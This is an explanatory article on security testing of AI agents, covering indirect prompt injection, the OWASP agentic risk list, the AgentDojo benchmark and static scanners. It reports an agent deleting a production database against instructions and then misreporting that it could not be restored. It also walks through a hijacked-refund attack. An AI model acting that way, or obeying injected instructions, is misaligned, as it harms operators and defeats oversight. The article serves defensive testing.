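# Automated security validation of AI agents before release and in production

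## What does it mean to validate an agent deployment?

Automated security validation of AI agents uses software to find out whether an attacker could make an AI agent do something its operator has forbidden. Companies do it before they release an agent and again while the agent is in use. The tools start from published catalogues of security failures, such as the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, test for the failures listed there, and report which tests the agent passed. The value of a pass depends first on exactly which system the tools tested.

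An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its outputs cause actions such as sending an email, running a program or changing a database record. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools.

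*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper on agents that manage computer infrastructure, describes the loop in which the model works. Given a goal, the model reasons over its context (the text available to it), chooses a tool and the arguments to call it with, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it judges the goal met. Every tool result is added to the context, so data from any tool can influence the next choice. Nobody fixes in advance which tool the agent will call. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, so a planted instruction can persist after the conversation it arrived in.

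### A support agent and its parts

An online shop might use an agent to handle its support email. The agent reads incoming messages, looks customers up in a database, sends replies and issues refunds. A description of this deployment that is complete enough to test would have to cover at least the following.

| Component | In the support agent |
|---|---|
| Model version | One particular release of a commercial language model, which the shop reaches over the network |
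| Instructions | The shop's standing text: answer politely, follow the refund policy, never refund more than $100 without a colleague's approval |
| Tools | Read the inbox, query the customer database, send email, issue a refund |
| Permissions | The credentials behind each tool: which records the query tool can read, how much the payment service will pay out at the agent's request |
| Memory | Notes on earlier exchanges with the same customer |
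| Data sources | Emails, customer records, the shop's policy pages |
| Guardrails | For instance, a rule in the payment service that rejects any refund above $100 |

The deployment is all of this together, as it runs. The $100 limit appears in the table twice, once in the instructions and once as a payment rule. The payment rule is more reliable because it holds whatever the model writes, while the model only usually follows its instructions. The payment rule is a guardrail, which is a filter or rule outside the model that can block an input, an output or an action.

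### Why the model alone is the wrong thing to test

The same model can pose different risks depending on the tools it is given. If an agent can only read order records, an attacker who fully controls its output can put a false summary on an employee's screen. If the agent can also issue refunds, the same attack can lose the company money. An agent that can't issue refunds can still leak customer records if it can both read them and send email, so read-only access is reassuring only if nothing else in the deployment can send data out.

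The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, and grants the component broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A more robust language model would not have helped, because the model plays hardly any part in the attack.

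*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and security firms, reviews an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but not before running one common network-diagnostic command. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and leak them through that command. Even if the model should have ignored the instructions, the vulnerability was in the list of permitted commands. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four widely used general-purpose agents and found that several protection mechanisms failed even against modest attackers. Running the agents securely took detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration.

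*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and argues for treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and enforcing security around it. This is a sound design rule, but the choice of model still matters. In a public attack competition described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants found far more successful attacks against some frontier models than against others. Replacing the model therefore changes a deployment's security even if everything else in the table stays the same, but the model's score alone is not enough to judge that security.

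### From a poisoned email to a refund

Agent testing focuses mainly on agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in data the agent reads make it do something its user did not ask for. An attack on the support agent could go like this.

1. The attacker writes to the support address. The email looks like a complaint about a late parcel, but one passage in it addresses the model and directs it to make a refund to which the attacker has no claim.
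2. The agent opens the email with its inbox tool. The text lands in the model's context, next to the shop's own instructions.
3. The model takes the passage for an instruction and looks up an order in the customer database.
4. It calls the refund tool for $90, to an account the attacker controls.
5. The payment service checks the credentials, which are the agent's own and perfectly valid, finds the amount below $100, and pays.
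6. The agent sends a friendly reply and closes the ticket.

The guardrail worked as designed but did not prevent the theft. A rule allowing refunds only to the card used for the order would have stopped this particular theft.

In this example, the user is the shop. A customer can request a refund by email but has no authority to order the agent to issue one. Legitimate requests are harder to distinguish from hijacking here than for an agent that summarises web pages, because the support agent's job is to act on strangers' requests. Someone who lies about a missing parcel and gets a refund under the normal policy has committed fraud but hasn't hijacked the agent.

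Some attacks on support agents come directly from the person in the conversation. In May 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reported, instructions circulated on Telegram for tricking Meta's AI support assistant into resetting the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts, and vandals briefly defaced accounts including that of the Obama White House. The attackers asked the assistant to attach a new email address to the account. Meta acknowledged the flaw and fixed it, according to Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*. A test suite made up only of poisoned documents could have missed this attack. As with attacks hidden in data, the damage came through a tool that changed something valuable based on what the model had concluded.

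Turning the refund theft into a test requires defining what counts as success for the attacker. In each scenario, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, pairs a legitimate user task with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants the agent to do. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the injection task. For the shop, the user task is to answer the complaint and the injection task is to issue the refund.

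The evidence is in the trajectory, which is the record of one run with its messages, tool calls, tool results and replies, and in the state the run leaves behind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A security test shouldn't rely on the agent's final message either. The reply in step 6 reads like good service, and the theft is visible only in the tool calls and the payment ledger.

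The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the harmful result defined in the test. The rate depends heavily on how the test defines that result. Suppose a tester sends the support agent 200 poisoned emails. In 30 runs the model calls the refund tool as the attacker intended, and in 24 of those the payment service refuses. The attack success rate is 15% if the test counts attempted refunds and 3% if it counts only refunds paid. Under the definition in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an action blocked before it executes is not a security violation, so the lower figure applies. A company that is about to loosen its payment rules should also know the higher figure, because the payment service might then allow refunds it now refuses.

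None of those 200 emails should affect a real customer or bank, so testers run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effect. For the shop, that means a copy of the agent with invented customers, a mail server that delivers no mail, and a payment service that only records requests. The more the sandbox simplifies the real systems, the less testers can infer from its results about the deployment.

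### Four activities that share a vocabulary

Product descriptions and policies use "validation", "testing" and "assessment" for at least four different activities. All four can produce reports organised under the same risk names, so they are easy to confuse.

**Scanning code and configuration**, or static analysis, inspects the deployment without running it. A scan of the shop's agent could find that the refund credential has no upper limit, or that a tool comes from an unknown publisher. It can't show whether the model would follow malicious instructions in an email.

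**Attacking a test copy** answers that last question for the attacks the tester tries. The tester sends hostile emails to the sandboxed agent and checks whether it issues refunds. The result applies to the copy, so it can be worthless if the live agent has different permissions.

**Monitoring the live agent** means watching its actions as they happen or soon after. A monitor might hold back a refund because the destination account is new. Monitoring shows how the agent behaves with its real data and permissions, but only in the situations that arise, so a month without alerts may mean only that nobody attacked.

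**Auditing the organisation** examines people and procedures, such as who approved the $100 limit, who reads the alerts at the weekend, and who has the authority to switch the agent off. An auditor works from documents, interviews and samples of records, which may show that a company is well run even if its agent would pay out on the first poisoned email.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance likewise treats sandbox tests and attack exercises, live monitoring, and governance as separate duties at different stages. It also uses "auditing" to mean that people and software together review an agent's own logs. That is closer to monitoring than to an audit of the company, so a claim that someone has "audited" an agent needs clarification.

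### Where ordinary software testing stops working

Part of any agent deployment is ordinary software that ordinary tests can cover. If the payment service should reject refunds above $100, a programmer can write a test that requests a $150 refund and checks that the service rejects it. The test gives the same result until someone changes the code. Software teams run thousands of such tests automatically on every change. Behavior that depends on the model is harder to test this way.

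An agent may answer an email correctly in one run and issue a refund in response to the same email in the next. The Australian Signals Directorate attributes such differences to randomness in the model's output, variations in the context and changing inputs from the environment. CAISI measured the effect in 2025 on agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five injection tasks, the average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The model and the percentages are long out of date, but repeated attempts still help an attacker, who can send 25 emails and needs only one to work. A single clean run is therefore weak evidence of security, and testers have to work out statistically how many runs they need, which is unnecessary when testing the $100 rule.

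The mixing of instructions and data is a deeper problem. It also occurs in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the comparison is misleading. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database in a form it can never treat as a command, and a reviewer can check that these queries are in place. A language model has no such separation, because the shop's instructions and the stranger's email form one sequence of text, from which the model predicts what comes next. Training and filters make the model less likely to obey the email, but its design does not rule this out. In the competition CAISI analysed, more than 400 participants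 made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and every model was successfully attacked at least once.

David C concludes that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. By this rule the shop's agent is badly designed, because one model reads mail from anybody and can also use the refund tool. The shop could give the refund decision to a separate program that never sees the email's text and checks only the order number against the records. The shop could then test that program in the ordinary way.

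An agent also lacks the fixed set of tasks that most software tests rely on. A phone app does a set of things its developer chose, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, so the developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's task arrives in everyday language and can change during the conversation. Anthropic reports that in a benchmark of simulated customer service, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy. The test marked the run as failed, while Anthropic considered the solution better for the customer. An airline might well consider it a failure too. Until someone decides whether exploiting a loophole is allowed, automated testing can't determine whether that run was a violation.

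Finally, a deployment keeps changing even when its owner doesn't touch it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that models, tools, search indexes, prompt templates and guardrail services may come from different providers, each with its own update cycle. The model vendor might retire the version the shop tested. A database supplier might add a free-text field that customers can fill in from the website, which would give hidden instructions a second way into the context. In either case, the shop's own code hasn't changed, but its old attack success rate was measured on a different deployment.

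## What are agents tested against?

Once a company has settled which deployment it is testing, it must decide which failures to look for, and it usually takes them from a published document. For agents, that document is often the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP released in December 2025. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community whose lists of security risks many companies use as a baseline. The list contains no tests that a company could run against an agent. This makes it misleading to call it "The Benchmark for Agentic Security", as three leaders of the work, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, did when they announced it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

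### Lists, benchmarks and standards

A risk list catalogues kinds of security failure and explains how each comes about. The online shop could check its support agent against one and notice, for instance, that it had never considered what happens when a stranger's email ends up in the agent's memory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* recommends comparing a planned agent with the list's categories early on, and adds that the list gives security teams a shared vocabulary. But an agent can't pass or fail a risk list until someone turns each entry into tests.

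A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. If two models run the same benchmark under the same conditions, their scores are comparable, which helps a company choose between them or find out whether a new defence has any effect. But the test cases take place in an environment invented by the benchmark's designers. No public benchmark contains the shop's refund tool or its $100 rule, so a good score is only indirect evidence about the shop's agent.

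A control standard sets out what a deployment must have or do, such as limits on credentials or a log of every tool call. An assessor can check many of these requirements with a yes-or-no question. A deployment can meet every requirement and still lose money, as the shop did in the refund theft.

### The ten entries

The definitions in the table below follow Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. Most of the examples come from *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the OWASP list's leaders. The details on Amazon Q come from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide by the security vendor Cycode. The details on postmark-mcp and Replit come from Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

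| Entry | What goes wrong | Example | Kind of example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent's goals or plans | EchoLeak: an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot send out internal data, without the victim clicking on anything | Researchers' demonstration |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q: an attacker tampered with a coding assistant that had more than 950,000 installs | Incident |
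| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with authority it inherited or borrowed and should not have | A powerful access token leaks from one agent to a lesser one, and an attacker uses the second agent to make private code public | Scenario |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, plugin or agent from a third party is malicious or compromised | postmark-mcp: a tool package shipped fifteen clean versions, then added one line that stole data | Incident |
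| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs code that nobody intended it to run | Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, read a hostile web page, ran commands from it and broke out of its container | Researchers' demonstration |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in the agent's stored notes or context distorts later tasks | Planted text entered the long-term memory of Google's Gemini and affected its answers weeks later | Researchers' demonstration |
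| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, intercepts or alters messages between agents | A fake agent registers with a copied description, and other agents send it privileged instructions | Scenario |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and tools | A monitoring agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents shut down working systems | Scenario |
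| ASI09 Human–Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent | A finance employee approves a fraudulent payment after the agent reports that it has checked the policy | Scenario |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent drifts or comes under an attacker's control and acts outside its purpose | Replit's coding agent deleted a production database against explicit instructions, then falsely reported that nobody could restore it | Incident |

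Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote at the launch that the ten risks "are not theoretical", but they named cases for only six of them and none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. Several of the six were attacks that researchers had built to show a weakness. The evidence has improved since. Help Net Security reports that OWASP's 2026 review of agent security supports nearly every category with published vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports, whereas the 2025 review consisted of plausible threats. One new case is a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. The backdoor was online for three hours in March 2026, during which the package was downloaded nearly 47,000 times.

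Much of this evidence comes from coding agents. Of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents, and the five with the most security advisories are all coding agents or frameworks for building agents. A company that uses an email agent can't estimate its own risk from these counts.

The entries also overlap. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten, according to Help Net Security. The refund theft fits equally under ASI01, because an email redirected the agent, and ASI02, because the harm came through a legitimate tool. It arguably fits under ASI03 too, because the attacker used the agent's authority to pay. One test email can therefore appear in a report as a test of three categories.

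### Who chose the entries

OWASP (2025) describes more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies. OWASP published a draft and took comments on it. Sotiropoulos lists the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Airbus and JPMorgan among the organisations consulted. A separate group of experts reviewed the result, including people from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle and the agent security company Zenity, according to OWASP's *Agentic AI Security Initiative* page.

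Some of these companies sell protection against the risks on the list. One of the list's leaders, Keren Katz, is a manager at the security company Tenable. This is hard to avoid because many of the people who have seen agents attacked work for such companies. The reviewers from NIST and the Turing Institute presumably have less at stake. Experts selected the risks using their judgement, informed by incidents, and the order of the entries is not a measured ranking of how often each failure happens.

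OWASP has since released a new edition of another of its lists, the Top 10 for LLM Applications (an LLM is a large language model). Michael Bargury of Zenity, who also reviewed the agentic list, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that this edition is the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. OWASP has not yet revised the agentic list this way. The only edition in its *Resources Library* is the December 2025 text, whose full title ends in "for 2026". OWASP still sorted incidents under that list in its roundup for July to September 2026.

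The names of the entries are less stable than their numbers. OWASP calls ASI01 both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Agent Behavior Hijack", and ASI06 both "Memory and Context Poisoning" and "Memory and Context Injection". A test report is easier to check if it gives the entry's number and the edition of the list.

### The neighbouring documents

The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers any software built on a language model, whether or not it can act. Its 2025 edition ranked prompt injection first and also included excessive agency, meaning that the software can do more than it should. Excessive agency ranks third in the September 2026 edition. The agentic list grew out of that entry and divides the subject much more finely, but it doesn't replace the older list. For example, the 2025 LLM edition includes "unbounded consumption", which has no entry of its own on the agentic list. That risk would apply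 if somebody flooded the shop's inbox with long emails to run up its model bill.

OWASP's MCP Top 10 is narrower. It covers risks in connections made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. These risks include exposed access tokens and tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions. Most of the list doesn't apply if the shop's programmers wired all four tools directly into the agent, but it becomes relevant once the shop connects, say, a parcel-tracking service through MCP.

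The OWASP AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a set of requirements that an assessor can verify, grouped by the level of assurance the organisation needs. A requirement for the shop in that style might be: "Verify that the refund credential cannot pay to any account other than the one used for the order." An assessor checking this would have found the flaw behind the refund theft without sending any hostile emails. But a standard can only help with controls its writers thought to require. Instructing the model to ignore commands in emails would not count as such a control, because nobody can verify that the model will always obey.

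The Agent Control Standard, which OWASP took over in 2026, concerns agents in operation. OWASP says agents must be "inspectable, traceable and instrumentable", so that an organisation can see what they do and enforce rules on their actions. Meeting this standard makes an agent easier to supervise, but does not establish whether a particular email would fool it.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems. The techniques are grouped by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, from reconnaissance to the theft of data. The refund theft would fall under the single category ASI01, but an investigator could use ATLAS to describe it as a sequence of steps, which is more useful for planning an attack exercise or comparing two incidents.

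OWASP and others have worked extensively to connect these documents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the new LLM edition links its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS. Another OWASP document links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to the controls in established security standards. These tables save companies from repeating paperwork, but they add no evidence. A tool that sends one poisoned email can use them to report a result under the LLM list, the agentic list and ATLAS, even though it ran only one test.

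### AgentDojo, a benchmark for hijacking

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), built at ETH Zurich and the security company Invariant Labs, is the best-known attempt to turn hijacking into a repeatable test. CAISI used it for the hijacking tests mentioned earlier. It simulates four settings in which an agent might work, each with its own tools and invented data. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. AgentDojo combines every user task with every injection task in the same setting.

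| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, car hire) | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The 629 cases reuse 27 attacker goals across different user tasks. This is sensible because an agent might ignore an instruction while summarising a calendar but follow the same one while paying a bill. However, the number of cases overstates the variety of attacks.

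In each test case, the agent receives a user task, and some of the data it needs for that task includes a placeholder filled with the attacker's text. The designers recorded the correct sequence of tool calls for every user task so that they could put the attack where the agent will look. Otherwise, an agent could pass by never opening the poisoned email. When the agent has finished, one program checks whether the user's task succeeded and another checks whether the attacker's did, by comparing the state of the simulated inbox or bank account before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a second language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model judging it.

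The benchmark reports three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the usual attack success rate, counted over the security cases.

The first two are there because an agent can resist attacks by refusing to do its work. Suppose the shop compares two versions of its support agent. One refuses so many requests that it completes only 20% of its normal tasks, but it never falls for an attack. The other completes 90% and falls for 4% of attacks. If the shop looked only at the attack success rate, it would pick the first version, even though it fails at most of its normal tasks.

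An agent can also seem secure because it is incompetent. In the 2024 tests, the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and the weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. Those models were of the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, so the scores are out of date, but the problem of interpreting such scores remains. AgentDojo addresses it with a further check, described in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), that gives the agent each injection task openly, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't complete the task even then, its failure to do so under attack isn't evidence that its defences work.

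Earlier benchmarks were simpler. InjecAgent, also from 2024, gives the model a single piece of hostile data as if a tool had returned it, so the model never has to plan the steps to reach that data. A task in AgentDojo, by contrast, can take up to 18 tool calls.

Debenedetti and colleagues argued that a fixed set of attacks would become outdated, since it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular one. They therefore designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks, tasks and defences. CAISI repaired bugs in the original cases, added three kinds of harm (running a program from an untrusted address, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails) and published the extended version. By June 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* counted more than 900 combinations of tasks. Researchers still use the framework to study testing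 itself. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four environments to learn whether a comparison between models holds when the attack arrives by another route.

AgentDojo has grown, and its original 629 cases are out of date as a measure of current agents. A score is hard to interpret without the benchmark version and the attacks used, and scores from different versions shouldn't appear on the same chart.

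Even the extended benchmark is narrow compared with the OWASP list. It tests ASI01 thoroughly, and the harm mostly comes through legitimate tools, as in ASI02. CAISI's additions cover part of ASI05. The original environments have no second agent to impersonate and no memory that lasts between sessions. They also have no employee for the agent to mislead, as in ASI09, which would be hard to score automatically anyway.

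### What it means to "cover" the list

Vendors have tied their products to the ASI numbers. Microsoft writes that agents made with Copilot Studio, its agent-building product, work with predefined actions, which limits their exposure to unexpected code execution (ASI05). It also writes that administrators can disable or restrict an agent, and links this to ASI07 and ASI08. The link to ASI07 is weak. Microsoft's own summary describes that entry as forged messages between agents that don't properly authenticate each other. Disabling an agent limits the damage after somebody notices the forgery, but it doesn't stop an agent from acting on the message before then.

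Microsoft presents these controls as examples of mitigation and doesn't claim that they remove the risks. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* similarly describes the company's monitoring product as helping to detect tool misuse and privilege abuse. Such a mapping becomes misleading when a sales presentation or supplier questionnaire shortens it to "covers the OWASP Agentic Top 10".

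A vendor could truthfully write that sentence if its product only files findings under ASI numbers, has some control related to each entry, or runs at least one test for each. Whichever is true, the sentence doesn't show how the shop's own agent behaves under attack. Some of the ten entries may also hardly apply to that agent. Sotiropoulos matches entries to types of agent, and he leaves out ASI04, ASI07 and ASI08 for a single agent that a company builds in-house. The shop's agent talks to no other agents, so a tool that reports a pass on ASI07 for it has tested nothing.

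In ordinary software testing, coverage is usually the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, which a tool can measure. Coverage of ASI01 can't be measured this way, because no one can list every text that might redirect a language model. A tester can measure coverage only against a plan written for a particular deployment.

Suppose the shop's tool sends the agent one email asking for a $90 refund to a stranger's account. The agent answers politely and issues no refund, so the report shows a green tick beside ASI01.

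That email tested one way into the agent and one goal. Hostile text could also arrive in an attachment, in a customer record field that customers fill in themselves, or in a note the agent saved after an earlier exchange. An attacker might instead want another customer's address, a false message sent to customers in the shop's name, or a planted note that takes effect next month. Four ways in and four goals make 16 combinations. If the agent might meet the text during any of eight kinds of legitimate task, there are 128 combinations, and ten styles of attack bring the total to 1,280. The green tick covers one of these, or less than 0.1%.

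An automated tool can run 1,280 cases, and a shop would know far more about its agent after running them. The shop would also have to decide whether a refund attempt that the payment service blocks is a failure. Under ASI01, the attempt should count as a failure because the email still redirected the agent.

A claim the shop could defend would therefore include the deployment tested, the date, the attack routes, the attacker's goals, the number of attempts and the definition of failure. It might read, "We ran 1,280 hijacking cases, one attempt each, against the support agent as configured on 1 October. There were nine attempted refunds, and none was paid." This is longer than "covers ASI01", and it still includes only the attacks that the shop and its tool supplier thought of.

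## What can a tool find without running the agent?

The online shop can have a tool examine its support agent's code and configuration before testing the agent with hostile emails. This static analysis needs few resources and no sandbox, and it usually gives the same result for the same files. It can establish what the agent is able to do, and often how an attacker's text could reach a dangerous operation.

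### Listing what the agent can do

A scan starts by listing the functions the model can call, the permissions and credentials they run with, the prompts, and any MCP servers (programs that offer tools over MCP). In an agent framework, programmers usually label each callable function in the code, so a scanner can find them all by searching for the label. The scan of the shop's agent finds four tools, their credentials and the standing instructions, but no MCP servers.

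*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a scanner that searches a server's code and tool descriptions for patterns that indicate what each tool could do to the outside world, such as write files or run commands. It then recommends restrictions, such as giving the server access only to the folders it needs. On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the static scan flagged both of those written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript. It could not yet parse JavaScript, so an empty report does not show that a server is safe.

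A test that ran the same servers in an isolated container flagged all nine. Five of them had different planted flaws but received the same risk score, so the test was presumably detecting behaviour they shared rather than the individual flaws.

### Following text to a dangerous operation

The second step is taint analysis. The scanner marks values an attacker might influence, such as the model's output, and follows them through the code. It reports a problem if a marked value reaches an operation that could do harm, such as running a command, without first passing a check that makes the value safe. Programmers call the starting point the source and the dangerous operation the sink.

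In the shop's agent, the model takes an order number from an email and passes it to the query tool. This flow is dangerous if the tool pastes the text into a database command, but harmless if it uses a parameterised query.

A scanner therefore has to do more than find the sink. The preprint *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives the example of three tools that contain the same command-running line. The first passes the model's text straight to it, the second overwrites the text with a fixed value, and the third accepts only values on an approved list. A scanner that searches only for that line reports all three.

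Cui's scanner found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 open-source agent projects, in 51 minutes on a laptop. It traced a possible flow from a source to 41% of them and found a possible safeguard around 13%. Cui then reproduced 22 behaviours under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 didn't count as vulnerabilities because of existing protections or limits on use. The 22 were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the remaining operations are vulnerable.

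Taint analysis finds real flaws. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 75 open-source projects, and the developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five.

### Comparing the agent's rights with its task

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the rights it needs for its job. A scanner can read many of the granted rights from configuration files, but the rights a program needs depend on the task. *SkillScope* (2026) describes an add-on that collects information about the user's computer and sends a report to a configured address. This behavior is legitimate if the user asked for such a report, but excessive if the user's request doesn't require it.

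Somebody therefore has to write down what the task requires. The shop could record that refunds go only to the card used for the order, and that the agent needs only the records of the customer it is answering. Comparing this record with the agent's credentials would show that the refund tool can pay any account and the query tool can read every customer's records. Without it, a scanner can only flag rights that would be too broad for almost any agent, such as access to a whole file system.

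Excess rights can matter even when nobody is attacking. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice of tools and found that most of them sometimes used a more powerful tool than they needed. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10% of the time. Many models switched to broader tools after a setback. If the shop left an administrator's database tool connected for convenience, a temporary fault in the ordinary query tool might lead the agent to use the administrator's tool instead.

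### Checking components for known flaws

To check components for known vulnerabilities, a scanner mostly looks up each one's name and version in public databases, so its results are only as current as those databases. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 602 security advisories, nearly six a day, that OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, accumulated between 31 January and 15 May 2026.

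Scanners look for unreported flaws using rules that describe what vulnerable code tends to look like. Most existing rules were written for web applications. Semgrep and CodeQL, two general-purpose scanners, found 21.7% and 13.8% of 217 OpenClaw vulnerabilities. After researchers added rules written for agents, the scanners found 66.8% and 75.1%. The researchers wrote these rules using only earlier advisories, so they could not have fitted them to the test cases. However, their scoring was generous because it counted any finding in a file that the eventual fix changed as a detection.

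The agent-specific rules also produced many false alarms. Semgrep with these rules reported 3,473 findings on the current OpenClaw code. Reviewing them would take about 289 hours at five minutes each. The researchers checked 25 findings from each scanner, and only six of the 50 were correct.

Other flaws leave no visible trace in the code. A scanner can't detect that an address is missing from a blocklist unless it is given the addresses that belong there. Similarly, the shop's refund rule correctly rejects anything above $100 but doesn't check the account, and nothing in the code shows that it should.

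### Scanning MCP servers

Connecting an MCP server brings in third-party text as well as code, because the model reads each tool's description to decide when to call it. Scanners check both the configuration and the descriptions. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), MCP-Scan looks for hidden instructions, unsafe settings and tools that have changed since the company approved them.

A malicious server can have innocent descriptions. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested MCP-Scan on malicious servers built for the purpose, and it caught only four, all with poisoned descriptions. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's scanner with only its local pattern rules, without the optional language-model analysis. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the tampered cases and 16.3% of the clean ones, so an alarm gave almost no indication of whether a case had been tampered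 with. It missed both reworded instructions and changes to what the server's code did.

Scanning the server's source code would catch some of those changes, but *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that source code can't show whether a running server enforces its access controls or how its operator has configured it. If the shop connected a parcel-tracking service, the service's published code might require a login that its operator had switched off.

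Combining several tools leaves gaps too. *MCP-38* (2026) compared five MCP security tools, some of which filter live traffic, against its own list of 38 threat categories. Together, the five tools covered at most 18 categories.

### Agent Audit

Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, combined several of these steps in one open-source program. Agent Audit, which dates from March 2026, runs four scanners:

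- The code scanner follows tainted values through Python functions and flags places where user text enters the system instructions.
- The credential scanner searches for passwords and access keys, and tries to discard placeholders.
- The configuration scanner parses nine MCP configuration formats and looks for overly broad file access, unverified servers and missing authentication, among other things.
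- The privilege scanner looks for programs with administrator rights and commands that run outside a sandbox.

Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score. A suspicious flow starts at 0.90 inside a function the model can call and at 0.55 elsewhere. If the scanner detects a recognised check, it multiplies the score by 0.20. That would lower a score of 0.90 to 0.18, and Agent Audit hides findings below 0.30. This keeps reports short, but one of the recognised checks only tests a value's type. Hostile text could pass a check that the value is text, and the finding would still be hidden.

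The developers tested the tool on their own benchmark of 22 code samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. Some samples reproduced published flaws, and others followed patterns seen in real agents.

| | Agent Audit | Semgrep | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 40 | 10 | 11 |
| Vulnerabilities missed | 2 | 32 | 26 |
| False alarms | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Agent Audit found 95% of the 42 vulnerabilities, and 87% of its findings were correct. Bandit, a general-purpose scanner for Python, has a reported detection rate of 29.7%, but its figures add up to 37 vulnerabilities instead of 42, so that rate isn't directly comparable with the others. Agent Audit found a much larger share than Bandit whichever total is right, partly because ten of the 42 vulnerabilities were in MCP configurations, which the general-purpose scanners weren't designed to interpret.

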